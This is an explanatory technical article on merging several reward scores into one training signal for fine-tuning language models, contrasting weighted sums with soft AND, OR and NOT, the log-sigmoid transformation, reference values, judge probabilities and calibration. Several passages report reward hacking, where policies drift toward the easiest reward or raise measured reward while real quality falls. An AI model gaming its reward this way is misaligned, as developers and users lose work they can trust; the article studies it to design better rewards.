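# Combining rewards with AND, OR and NOT when fine-tuning language models

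## The task: several rewards, one training signal

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually want its responses to have several properties, such as being helpful, harmless and accurate. Each property gets its own score, called a reward, but the training procedure needs a single number for every response. The usual solution is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. Logical composition instead treats each reward as the degree to which a statement about the response is true, such as "this response is helpful", and joins the statements with soft versions of AND, OR and NOT.

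Both methods are used in the last stage of training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and has been trained on example answers to instructions. The model at this point is the base model, written π0. For any prompt x, it gives every possible response y some probability. This distribution over responses is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the family of methods used in this last stage. Fine-tuning moves the policy's probability towards responses with high rewards.

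### Learning a score from comparisons

Some rewards come from rules, such as a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Others come from a judge model, a language model instructed to grade responses. The most common approach is to train a reward model on comparisons, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The reward model is a neural network that learns to give the preferred responses higher scores. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build one, which is to add a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs one number, the score r(x, y), instead of the next word.

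What ties scores to comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ at

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2.20 gives 90% and a difference of 4.60 gives 99%. Training adjusts the network to raise the log-probability that this formula assigns to the annotators' choices. The loss for a pair is about 0.1 if the network scores the preferred response 2.20 points above the other, and about 2.3 if it scores it 2.20 points below, so the second case leads to a larger correction.

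The model makes the strong assumption that one number per response accounts for every comparison. Suppose people prefer a first response to a second 90% of the time, and the second to a third 90% of the time. The model then predicts that they prefer the first to the third almost 99% of the time, whether or not real annotators would agree. The textbook describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

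Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A raw score of 3 could therefore belong to an excellent response on one prompt and a poor one on another. To give scores a fixed point, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that". The score of the reference response is called the reference value, ref. The difference r − ref is the log-odds that the response beats the reference, so it is positive if the response would win more often than not and negative if it would usually lose.

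### What fine-tuning maximises

Let u(x, y) stand for the one number that training uses. With a single property, u can simply be the score r. Fine-tuning looks for the policy π that maximises, on average over prompts,

expected u(x, y) − γ · KL(π ‖ π0).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, where KL is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)). KL is zero when the policy matches the base model and grows as the policy moves away from it. The penalty is meant to preserve what the model learned in earlier training, and its strength γ sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset a given increase in KL.

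This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ).

To see why, let Z be the sum of the right-hand side over all responses to the prompt. The objective then equals γ·log Z − γ·KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 2.7 when γ = 1, 7.4 when γ = 0.5, and 1.6 when γ = 2. A response that the base model would never produce stays at probability zero, however high its reward. Two responses with the same u keep the relative odds that the base model gave them.

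Real training runs only approach this optimum. They sample responses, score them and adjust the policy slightly, using algorithms such as PPO, which Wang and colleagues used, or the newer GRPO, which scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt. The formula still shows which policy is optimal for a given reward, regardless of how close an algorithm gets to it.

### Why several scores become one

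The training objective takes only one reward, u. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trace the main algorithms from REINFORCE (1992) through PPO to GRPO and find that they all share the same objective, the expected value of a single reward.

A developer with two reward models could try to maximise both expected scores separately. In general no policy does that, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out, because the policy that is best on one reward is seldom best on the other. When one reward model ranks a response first and the other ranks it last, the training step needs some rule for whether to make that response more or less probable. A composite reward is such a rule. The weighted sum is the simplest one:

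u = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

In 2024 Wang and colleagues called a weighted sum of rewards the most common way to align a model to several objectives, and it still seems to be. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* describes it as "the dominant practical workaround". *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) presents it as a standard first step under GRPO, which then subtracts the group's average total from each response's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

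Researchers who propose a replacement for the weighted sum have some reason to present it as the norm, so an account from people who trained with one is useful. The practitioner report *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a reward for a tool-using model that adds points for a correct answer and for grounding, and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and the number of actions. The developers found this reward easy to understand and tune, and it produced better behaviour than a reward for correctness alone. They also found a structural flaw. The model earns the grounding points even when its answer is wrong, so the reward encourages correct answers without requiring them.

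### Two responses with the same total

A small example, adapted from Wang and colleagues, shows the problem. Two responses to the same prompt, X and Y, are scored on two properties, A and B. Each score is relative to the reference value for its property.

| Response | Score on A | Score on B | Chance of beating the reference on A | Chance of beating the reference on B | Equal-weight sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
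| X | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% | 4.4 |
| Y | −0.20 | 4.60 | 45% | 99% | 4.4 |

If A is helpfulness and B is harmlessness, Y might be a very cautious answer that doesn't help the user much. Y falls slightly below the reference on A, while X is comfortably above it on both properties. A developer who wants both properties should prefer X, but the two answers have the same summed reward. By the formula for π*, fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Under GRPO, X and Y get the same advantage if they appear in the same group.

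This is compensation, where a high score on one property makes up for a low score on another. Because the rate of exchange is constant, the trade-offs become stranger at extreme scores. If Y gained another 2 points on B and lost 2 on A, its total would stay the same, but its chance of beating the reference on B would rise only from 99% to 99.9%, while its chance on A would drop from 45% to 10%. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that a linear sum doesn't give lower priority to improving a reward that is already satisfactorily high.

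Putting more weight on A fixes the ranking for this pair. With weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, X gets 2.20 and Y gets 1.72. But the same weights give 2.68 to a response with Y's scores swapped, 4.60 on A and −0.20 on B, which puts it above X. No fixed weights can rank X above both Y and the swapped response, because X's scores lie exactly halfway between theirs, and so does its weighted sum. Fixed weights therefore can't express a preference for "good on both" here.

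*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how very different sets of scores collapse into one number, and the policy drifts towards whichever reward is easiest to raise. The paper's remedy is to change the weights during training to emphasise the rewards on which the model lags, which can help a neglected property recover over the course of a run. At any one step, though, the composite reward is still a weighted sum, so the argument about X and its two rivals still holds.

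Sometimes the developer wants a gain on one reward to make up for a loss on another. If they would accept a slightly longer response in return for a clearer one, a weight can reasonably express that trade-off. Weights are a problem when they have to represent a requirement. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that weights allow different priorities but also fix how gains on one check make up for losses on another. A developer who wants both checks satisfied still has to set that trade-off.

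### Statements in place of weights

The alternative starts from how the developer would describe a good response. In the example, that description is "good on A AND good on B", which X satisfies and Y does not.

Other aims call for OR or NOT. When a model may be unable to answer a question, a developer might want it to give a correct answer OR admit that it does not know. It would be odd to penalise a correct answer for lacking an admission of ignorance. Y would do very well under "good on A OR good on B". A developer may also want to rule something out, as in "helpful AND NOT repetitive", where the available reward model measures repetition and a high score is undesirable.

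When every property is pass or fail, AND is the product of the check scores, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The product is 1 only if the response passes every check. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* calls this an all-pass reward and notes that a response that passes nine checks out of ten gets the same zero as one that passes none, and that if no response in a GRPO group passes them all, the rewards give the policy nothing to learn from. Averaging the scores separates responses that pass most checks from those that pass few, but it lets passes compensate for failures again, since a response with nine passes out of ten gets the same reward whichever check it fails.

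Soft connectives are meant to keep the meaning of the all-pass reward without its abruptness. They work on degrees of truth, numbers between 0 and 1, so a response can satisfy "good on A AND good on B" to varying degrees. Reward model scores suit this well because they are already graded, but they first need converting to that scale. Wang and colleagues convert them by taking the sigmoid of r − ref, then train the policy on the logarithm of the result, called the log-sigmoid transformation.

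The approach goes back to *Reward Model Aggregation* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a short paper that proposed combining reward models "using logical operations". It was presented as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on instruction tuning and instruction following. The abstract reports that the methods beat traditional ways of combining rewards and that the choice of reference values matters. It gives no figures and does not list the operations, so readers can't tell from it whether OR and NOT were part of the original proposal.

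The workshop paper's five authors also wrote the longer 2024 paper, with Jonathan Berant and Jacob Eisenstein. The logic in the longer paper is explicit, but it covers only AND, which is less than the phrase "logical operations" might suggest. Wang and colleagues aim for a model whose responses are "good" on all target properties, and they derive a composite reward for AND from that goal. For OR and NOT, a developer has to turn to other work, including the older mathematics of fuzzy logic, which treats truth as a matter of degree.

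## Turning each score into a degree of truth

A formula such as "helpful AND harmless" takes degrees of truth between 0 and 1 as inputs, while a reward model can output any number. A sigmoid can map that number into the right range, but it is harder to make 0.9 mean the same thing on every prompt and for every property.

### Why raw scores cannot enter a formula

Reward model scores have no fixed zero, because adding any function of the prompt, C(x), to them leaves the Bradley-Terry fit unchanged. This doesn't matter for a weighted sum, since the shift adds the same amount to every response to a prompt and so doesn't change the optimal policy. But it can change the result of a logical connective. If AND takes the lower of two scores, a response that scores 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness loses to one that scores 3 and 1.5, by 1 to 1.5. If the helpfulness model scored everything 5 points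 higher on this prompt, the first response would win, by 2 to 1.5, even though the model's predictions about human preferences would be the same. Wang and colleagues point out that any non-linear transformation has this problem, so applying the sigmoid to the raw score doesn't solve it.

Different reward models also use different scales. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 scores them −1.3 and −19.3, and the reward model ArmoRM scores them 0.084 and 0.032. The sigmoid turns the Skywork scores into 0.21 and about four in a billion, and the ArmoRM scores into 0.52 and 0.51. None of these four values is a sensible degree of truth for "this answer is correct".

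### Deriving the log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues start by defining "good". A response is good on a property if people would prefer it to the reference response for the same prompt. Let G = 1 mean that the response is good. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

P(G = 1 | x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − ref(x)).

A shift C(x) raises r and ref equally, so it no longer has any effect.

The next step is to say what the fine-tuned policy should do. Wang and colleagues want it to behave like the base model conditioned on the response being good. Imagine sampling responses from the base model, asking a person whether each one beats the reference, and keeping only those that do. By Bayes' rule, the responses that remain follow the distribution

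p(y | x, G = 1) ∝ π0(y|x) · P(G = 1 | x, y).

A response with a 90% chance of being good passes this filter twice as often as one with a 45% chance. To make the filter stricter or looser, Wang and colleagues raise that chance, P(G = 1 | x, y), to the power 1/γ. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. Setting γ = 0.5 squares the probability, which has the same effect as requiring the response to pass the original filter twice, independently.

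The KL-penalised objective has the optimum π* ∝ π0 · exp(u/γ). It matches the target if exp(u/γ) equals P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/γ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by γ gives u = log P(G = 1 | x, y), and therefore

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − ref(x)).

The degree of truth for a score r is p = σ(r − ref), and the reward for training is log p. The sigmoid σ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and the logarithm comes from the training objective.

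If a reward model was trained on pass/fail labels instead of comparisons, its score already estimates the log-odds that the response is good. The transformation is then log σ(r), with no reference value.

### What happens to high scores

In the earlier example, response X has a degree of truth of 0.90 on both A and B, while response Y has 0.45 on A and 0.99 on B. X's raw score is 2.40 higher than Y's on A and 2.40 lower on B. After the log-sigmoid transformation, X's score is 0.69 higher on A and only 0.10 lower on B, because X was already likely to be good on B.

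The slope of the transformation explains the change. If the raw score rises slightly, log p rises by 1 − p times as much.

| r − ref | Degree of truth p | Transformed reward log p | Slope 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4.60 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| −2.20 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Far below the reference, the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score. Far above it, the reward is nearly flat.

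Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw scores differ by about 2.3, so with γ = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would see little difference between the two responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart. A weaker KL penalty widens the gap between the methods. With γ = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by roughly ten billion with raw scores and 1.1 with transformed rewards.

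The two rewards agree at the other end of the scale. An improvement from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 10 under either one, so the policy still has a strong incentive to improve its worst responses.

The logarithm matters for those bad responses. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use p itself as the reward. They argue that a bounded reward makes training more stable, especially for the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future reward. But the slope of p is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the policy gains little from turning a terrible response into a bad one. Its optimum is also no longer the base model conditioned on "good".

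### Choosing the reference value

This definition of "good" makes sense only if the reference is well chosen. Wang and colleagues advise setting the reference at the level of a good response that the language model can realistically produce, in a range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. A canned refusal works as the reference for harmlessness, and a response with p = 0.5 is then about as harmless as declining to answer. The same refusal would be a poor reference for helpfulness, because almost any attempt at an answer would be more helpful.

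For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sample 64 responses to each training prompt from the base model and aim for the 85th percentile of their scores. They assume that the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, then train one model to predict its mean from the prompt and another to predict its standard deviation. The reference value is

ref(x) = mean(x) + s · sd(x).

Setting s to 0.7 gives roughly the 75th percentile, and setting it to about 1.04 gives the 85th. Both models use only the prompt, so a new prompt doesn't require another 64 samples.

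Setting the reference at a percentile of the base model's scores fixes how many of its responses count as better, but their degrees of truth still depend on how widely the scores vary. If the reference is the 85th percentile, a typical response scores 1.04 standard deviations below it. That response's degree of truth is about 0.26 if the standard deviation is 1 point and 0.04 if it is 3 points, so "good" is much harder to reach on prompts where the scores vary widely.

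If the reference is too low, most responses get degrees of truth close to 1, and training stops rewarding improvement too early. If it is too high, every response falls where log σ(r − ref) is almost equal to r − ref, so the policy is effectively training on the raw score again. A developer can check for both problems before training by scoring a sample of the base model's responses. Values of p bunched near 1 suggest the reference is too low, and values bunched near 0 suggest it is too high. When several properties are combined, the references also affect how much each property counts, as weights do in a weighted sum.

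Fu and colleagues use a simpler reference. They sample responses from the reference model, usually the model that training starts from, and average σ(r − ref) over them. This gives the probability of beating one of these responses chosen at random. A single sample per prompt was enough for good performance. When they compared several S-shaped functions, the versions that subtracted a reference consistently had higher win rates than those that did not.

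They also trained the small model Gemma2-2B with PPO, using the log-sigmoid transformation with an 85th-percentile reference. This did not prevent reward hacking. The measured reward kept rising while the model's judged win rate against the starting model fell. After one epoch, the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 47.6%, compared with 0.1% for raw scores and 70.8% for Fu and colleagues' own method. The transformation avoided the collapse that raw scores caused, but the model still ended up slightly worse than it started. Fu and colleagues' method differs from the log-sigmoid one in both the reference and the logarithm, so the experiment can't show which caused the gap. One possible explanation is that the reference was too high for this reward model.

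### Pass/fail checks and thresholds

Rule-based checks already give degrees of truth, although only 0 and 1, but many tasks don't suit them. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the maths problems in their exam data had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify, and the share across other subjects was 45.4%. In the log form, a failed check gives log 0, which is minus infinity. This is correct for conditioning on a pass, which removes every failed response, but a training algorithm needs a finite number, such as the logarithm of a small positive floor.

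Word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer runs from 0 to 1, but it is a poor measure of how true it is that the answer is correct. Su and colleagues tried to soften a rule-based check by replacing it with this overlap. In one pair of training runs, average maths accuracy was 57.2% with the check and 41.7% with the overlap. They suspect that redundant words lowered the scores of correct answers.

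Developers can also convert a graded score to pass or fail. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), a method for building rubrics, splits graded items at the midpoint of their scale when a task requires pass/fail items. The argument for discarding detail is that some of it is spurious. In the Wimbledon example from Viswanathan and colleagues, Skywork V1 scores two correct answers 18 points apart and gives a wrong answer, Jack Sock, −18.8, slightly above Farah. A policy trained on those scores would learn preferences unrelated to the question.

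Viswanathan and colleagues show that a threshold can in theory remove this noise without misclassifying any response. If responses fall into distinct quality levels and the reward model's error is always less than half the distance between levels, a threshold midway between two adjacent levels separates them perfectly and treats all responses within a level alike.

In practice nobody knows where the levels lie. When Viswanathan and colleagues cut Skywork V1's scores at the median, the share of equally good or equally bad pairs treated as ties rose from 42% to 60%, but the share of good-bad pairs ranked correctly fell from 99% to 68%. A median puts about half the responses on each side, however many of them are good.

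Their own method groups responses whose scores are too close for the reward model to separate reliably, then uses each group's rank as the reward. It treated 53% of equal pairs as ties and still ranked 97% of unequal pairs correctly. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, the grouped rewards beat the raw ones by more than a standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons. They report no significant losses in the others. But with Skywork V2 under the stronger KL penalty, mean accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one run failed. This drop did not count as significant because the spread between runs was so large.

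Group ranks can't serve as degrees of truth, because something always ranks first, even when every response is bad. Using a reference value avoids this. The sigmoid of r − ref, where r is the score and ref is the reference value, acts as a soft threshold that the developer sets based on what counts as good rather than on the current scores.

### A judge's probability of "Yes"

A judge model can provide a degree of truth more directly. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show the judge a question, a response and one rubric criterion, and ask whether the response satisfies it. They then read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and compute

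D = log P(Yes) − log P(No), p = σ(D).

The formula has the same form as the one for reward models, but it needs no reference response to set the zero point, because D = 0 already means that the judge assigns "Yes" and "No" equal probability. Thresholding p at 0.5 gives the judge's pass/fail verdict.

Su and colleagues compared probabilities with plain verdicts as training rewards, using judges that could see an expert's reference answer. The two performed about equally on maths. On questions from many subjects, probabilities gave higher accuracy in four of six pairs of runs, and the largest difference was 31.2% against 27.3%. Accuracy was about the same in one of the other pairs and 1.5 points lower with probabilities in the last. Su and colleagues think probabilities add little in maths because the judge is almost always certain about the answers, and help more when correctness is harder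 to judge.

A bigger problem arises when a rubric has many criteria, because judges separate met from unmet more widely on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They define a criterion's reward gain as the average D of responses that meet it minus the average D of those that don't. With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every criterion, the gain averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. If a developer averages D over the criteria, those with larger gains count for more, even when the nominal weights are equal.

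Equalising the gains, the obvious remedy, made rankings less accurate in Fan and colleagues' tests. They used the true labels to shift and stretch each criterion's scores until unmet responses averaged 0 and met ones averaged 1. They then measured how often the averaged scores correctly ranked a whole group of responses by the number of criteria met. On PointRubric, this exact ranking accuracy fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.89% to 79.14% on the same data and from 36.99% to 21.95% on a second dataset, whose labels came from a model's review. Equalising the probabilities σ(D) also lowered accuracy in all four settings, though less sharply.

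Stretching a score also stretches its errors. Suppose the judge's typical error is 4 points on two criteria, one with a gain of 20 and the other with a gain of 2. After equalising, the typical errors are 0.2 and 2, so the criterion that the judge can barely assess contributes ten times as much noise as the other. Unequal gains partly reflect how well the judge can assess each criterion, and equalising discards that information.

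Converting D to a probability limits how far one extreme score can pull the total, but it can also leave few intermediate values. Fan and colleagues found that 94% of Mistral-7B's probabilities on PointRubric were above 0.98 or below 0.02. With probabilities this extreme, a soft AND would behave much like a check that every criterion passes. Dividing D by a constant before applying the sigmoid spreads the values out, but even dividing by 32 raised exact ranking accuracy only from 74.58% to 75.30%.

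The probabilities did better as a training reward than these rankings suggest. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO and tested it on WritingBench, where its score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw D and to 48.5 with probabilities. Their own method, which clips D to an interval estimated from each group of responses, reached 52.2, but the clipped scores, like the group ranks, depend on the other responses in the group. All these experiments averaged the criteria, so they don't show how unequal gains would affect a product or a minimum.

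### Probability of being good and degree of goodness

A value of 0.5 from a judge can mean either that a response is almost certainly mediocre or that it is equally likely to be excellent or terrible. *Judging the Judges* (2026) distinguishes these cases by using the probabilities that a judge assigns to ratings from 1 to 5 to compute both an expected rating and a confidence. The expected rating is 3 whether the judge puts all the probability on 3 or splits it evenly between 1 and 5, but the confidence is high in the first case and low in the second.

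The log-sigmoid transformation uses the probability p that a response is good. A response with a small improvement that everyone notices could beat the reference 99% of the time, while a far more ambitious response that divides readers might win only 70% of the time. So p measures how reliably people would prefer a response, not necessarily how much better it is. An expected rating rescaled from 0 to 1 is instead a degree of goodness, the kind of value used in fuzzy logic. A developer can still train on its logarithm, but the result is no longer the base model conditioned on an event, because the rescaled rating isn't the probability of any event.

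Labelled outcomes can turn grades into probabilities. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a training method for tool-using models, a judge grades each subgoal from 0 to 3. The method then looks up how often tasks with that grade ended in success and adjusts the reward to match. If tasks graded 2 succeed about as often as tasks graded 3, the reward for a 2 goes up.

A probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 80% of the responses with p = 0.8 are good. Calibration matters when a formula compares properties. If an overconfident judge gives one property 0.9 instead of 0.7, and another property correctly gets 0.8, taking the minimum picks the wrong property as the weaker one. Calibration also matters in training, where the ratio between two values of p determines how far the policy shifts from one response to another. It doesn't matter for choosing the best of several responses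 to one prompt on a single property, since only the order counts.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, calibrate a judge's probability that a maths answer is correct with the formula

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

They fit a and b to 1,024 labelled responses and then keep them fixed. The constant b sets the zero and a sets the scale, both of which raw scores lack. Unlike equalising the gains, this kind of fit shrinks an uninformative score. If the judge's scores are only weakly related to correctness, the best a is small, and every p′ moves towards the overall rate of correct answers.

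Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI, so independent confirmation would be useful. When the judge provided the reward, GRPO training raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key. During training, the judge's expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, was 0.074. An ordinary judge built on the same model had an error of 0.141 after the same two-parameter fit, so the fit alone did not guarantee good calibration.

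A low calibration error isn't sufficient either. If 70% of all responses are correct, a judge that assigns 0.7 to each is perfectly calibrated, but the policy can't learn anything from its scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore rely on measures that also depend on how well the judge distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

Calibration can also fail when the prompts or the policy change. On problems that the base model mostly fails, Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge gave an average probability of 0.28, though only 17% of the answers were correct. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference matched the measured win rate well until reward hacking began.

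## Choosing an AND: every property at once

To train on "helpful AND harmless", a developer needs a function that combines two degrees of truth into one. If the degrees of truth are probabilities, that function follows from the argument behind the log-sigmoid transformation and one added assumption.

### The probability that every property holds

Wang and colleagues write Gᵢ = 1 when a response beats its reference on property i. They extend their single-property target by conditioning the base model on every Gᵢ being 1, so the reward becomes the log-probability that the response is good on all properties:

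u(x, y) = log P(G₁ = 1, G₂ = 1, …, Gₙ = 1 | x, y).

Each reward model estimates the probability for its own property, and the separate probabilities don't determine this joint one. Suppose half of all annotators would call a response helpful and half would call it harmless. The chance that a random annotator would call it both is 50% if the same people give both verdicts, and zero if the two groups don't overlap.

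Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, once the prompt and the response are fixed, the judgement on each property is independent of the judgements on the others. The joint probability is then the product p₁p₂…pₙ, and the reward is

u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + log σ(r₂ − ref₂) + … + log σ(rₙ − refₙ).

So AND is the sum of the scores after each one goes through the log-sigmoid transformation. Adding logarithms also avoids underflow, where the product of many small numbers becomes too small for the computer to represent. *logLTN* (2023), a paper on training neural networks with fuzzy logic, gives this as a reason to use the log-product.

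The assumption still allows helpful responses to be less harmless on average, because it concerns the verdicts on a single response, not patterns across responses. If everyone agreed about a response, each p would be 0 or 1 and the assumption would hold. It fails when people's verdicts on the same response are correlated across properties, for example because lenient annotators judge it both helpful and harmless and strict ones judge it neither.

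In the running example, X has a degree of truth of 0.90 on both properties, so its joint probability is 0.81. Y has 0.45 on A and 0.99 on B, which gives 0.4455. With γ = 1, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of X relative to Y by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. The sum of raw scores left these odds unchanged. With γ = 0.1, the factor is nearly 400. A response with Y's two values swapped also gets 0.4455, so X ranks above both, which no fixed weights on the raw scores could achieve.

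### How much each score counts

The slope on each score is still 1 − pᵢ, as it was for a single property. For X it is 0.10 on each property. For Y it is 0.55 on A and 0.01 on B, so a small improvement on A raises the reward 55 times as much as the same improvement on B. Reinforcement learning uses only the reward each response receives and doesn't differentiate it, but the slope still matters because it determines how much the rewards of two similar responses differ.

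With two properties, the weaker one always gets at least half of the total push. With more than two, the weakest gets the largest single share, but that share can be well under half. For example, if one property is at 0.5 and ten others are at 0.9, the weak one has a slope of 0.5 and the others' slopes add up to 1.0, so two thirds of the push goes to properties that are already high.

If every score is far below its reference, u is again almost the plain sum of raw scores, so a gain on one property offsets an equal loss on another. Suppose one response scores 6 points below the reference on both properties, and another scores 9 below on A and 3 below on B. Their totals are equal, and the AND reward raises the odds of the balanced response by a factor of only 1.04. The reward works as an AND when the policy can reach the references.

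### T-norms and two functions that resemble them

The product is one of many functions that logicians have proposed for a soft AND. The standard family is the t-norms. As *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which describes a framework for training neural networks on logical statements, sets out, a t-norm T takes two numbers between 0 and 1, returns a third, and meets four conditions:

- the order of the inputs doesn't matter, so T(a, b) = T(b, a);
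- the grouping doesn't matter, so T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c);
- raising an input never lowers the result;
- joining a statement with a certainly true one changes nothing, so T(a, 1) = a.

Together, the last two conditions limit compensation. Since b is at most 1, T(a, b) is at most T(a, 1) = a, and by symmetry it is at most b. A response that scores 0.45 on helpfulness can't score more than 0.45 overall, however harmless it is. Some compensation is still possible below that limit. The product gives 0.45 to a response with scores of 0.5 and 0.9, but only 0.42 to a more balanced one with 0.6 and 0.7.

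Two other t-norms are the minimum, min(a, b), and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(0, a + b − 1). The Łukasiewicz t-norm starts at 1, subtracts the amount by which each property's score falls short of 1, and replaces any negative result with zero.

Two other functions do a similar job without meeting the four conditions. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, use both to train language models that modify drug molecules, where a candidate must improve on some properties and hold steady on others. One is the geometric mean, (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(1/n). The other is a smooth minimum,

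−(1/k) · log(e^(−kp₁) + e^(−kp₂) + … + e^(−kpₙ)),

which approaches the true minimum as k grows. Neither leaves a value unchanged when joined with a perfect score. The geometric mean of a and 1 is √a, and the smooth minimum of two perfect scores is 1 − (log 2)/k.

The table compares the five functions on X and Y. The slopes show how fast the result rises with the degree of truth on A and on B.

| Function | Value for X | Slopes for X (A, B) | Value for Y | Slopes for Y (A, B) |
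| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.81 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.99, 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | tied: no gain unless both rise | 0.45 | 1, 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.80 | 1, 1 | 0.44 | 1, 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74, 0.34 |
| Smooth minimum, k = 10 | 0.83 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.996, 0.004 |

All five give X the higher score, but they differ in how they score Y. Wherever the Łukasiewicz AND is above zero, it equals the sum of the degrees of truth minus a constant, so its slopes are equal. It therefore gives Y 0.44, the same as a response with 0.72 on both properties. It scores X above Y only because the sigmoid has already flattened Y's very high score on B.

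Gao and colleagues describe the geometric mean as a continuous approximation of the minimum. The approximation is loose for Y, whose geometric mean of 0.67 is much closer to its ordinary average, 0.72, than to its minimum, 0.45. It is better when one value is near zero. For example, the geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.10, while their average is 0.50.

The logarithm of the geometric mean of n criterion scores is 1/n times the logarithm of their product. It therefore ranks responses in the same order, and training on it is the same as training on the log-product with a KL penalty n times as strong. This equivalence fails when the reward is the geometric mean itself, as in Gao and colleagues' GRPO version, or when the number of criteria varies from prompt to prompt.

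The case for curved functions is strongest when the trade-off between two properties bends inwards, so that a balanced response scores lower on both than a straight line between the extremes would suggest. Gao and colleagues believe this is typical of competing drug properties. Suppose the best available responses have degrees of truth (0.9, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.9). Every weighted average ranks one of the extremes first. The geometric mean gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.30, so it ranks the balanced response first. But this depends on how sharply the curve bends. If the balanced response had only 0.25 on each property, the geometric mean would rank it below the extremes, while the minimum would still rank it first.

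Their reward for holding a property steady is itself an AND, since it multiplies one sigmoid for "above the lower limit" by another for "below the upper limit". If the steepness of each sigmoid is 5 divided by the permitted change, a molecule that keeps its original value gets 0.99, one exactly at a limit gets 0.5, and one that changes by twice the permitted amount gets less than 0.01.

Gao and colleagues use the smooth minimum with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that compares responses within the group separately for each property before combining the results. These relative scores can be negative, which rules out the geometric mean. With k = 1, a response that is one standard deviation above average on one property and one below on another gets −1.13, while a response that is average on both gets −0.69. An ordinary sum would tie them. In the ablation, both this version and the geometric mean produced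 more successful molecules than an arithmetic mean did. However, the relative scores aren't degrees of truth, because a molecule can be well above average on a property on which the whole group does badly.

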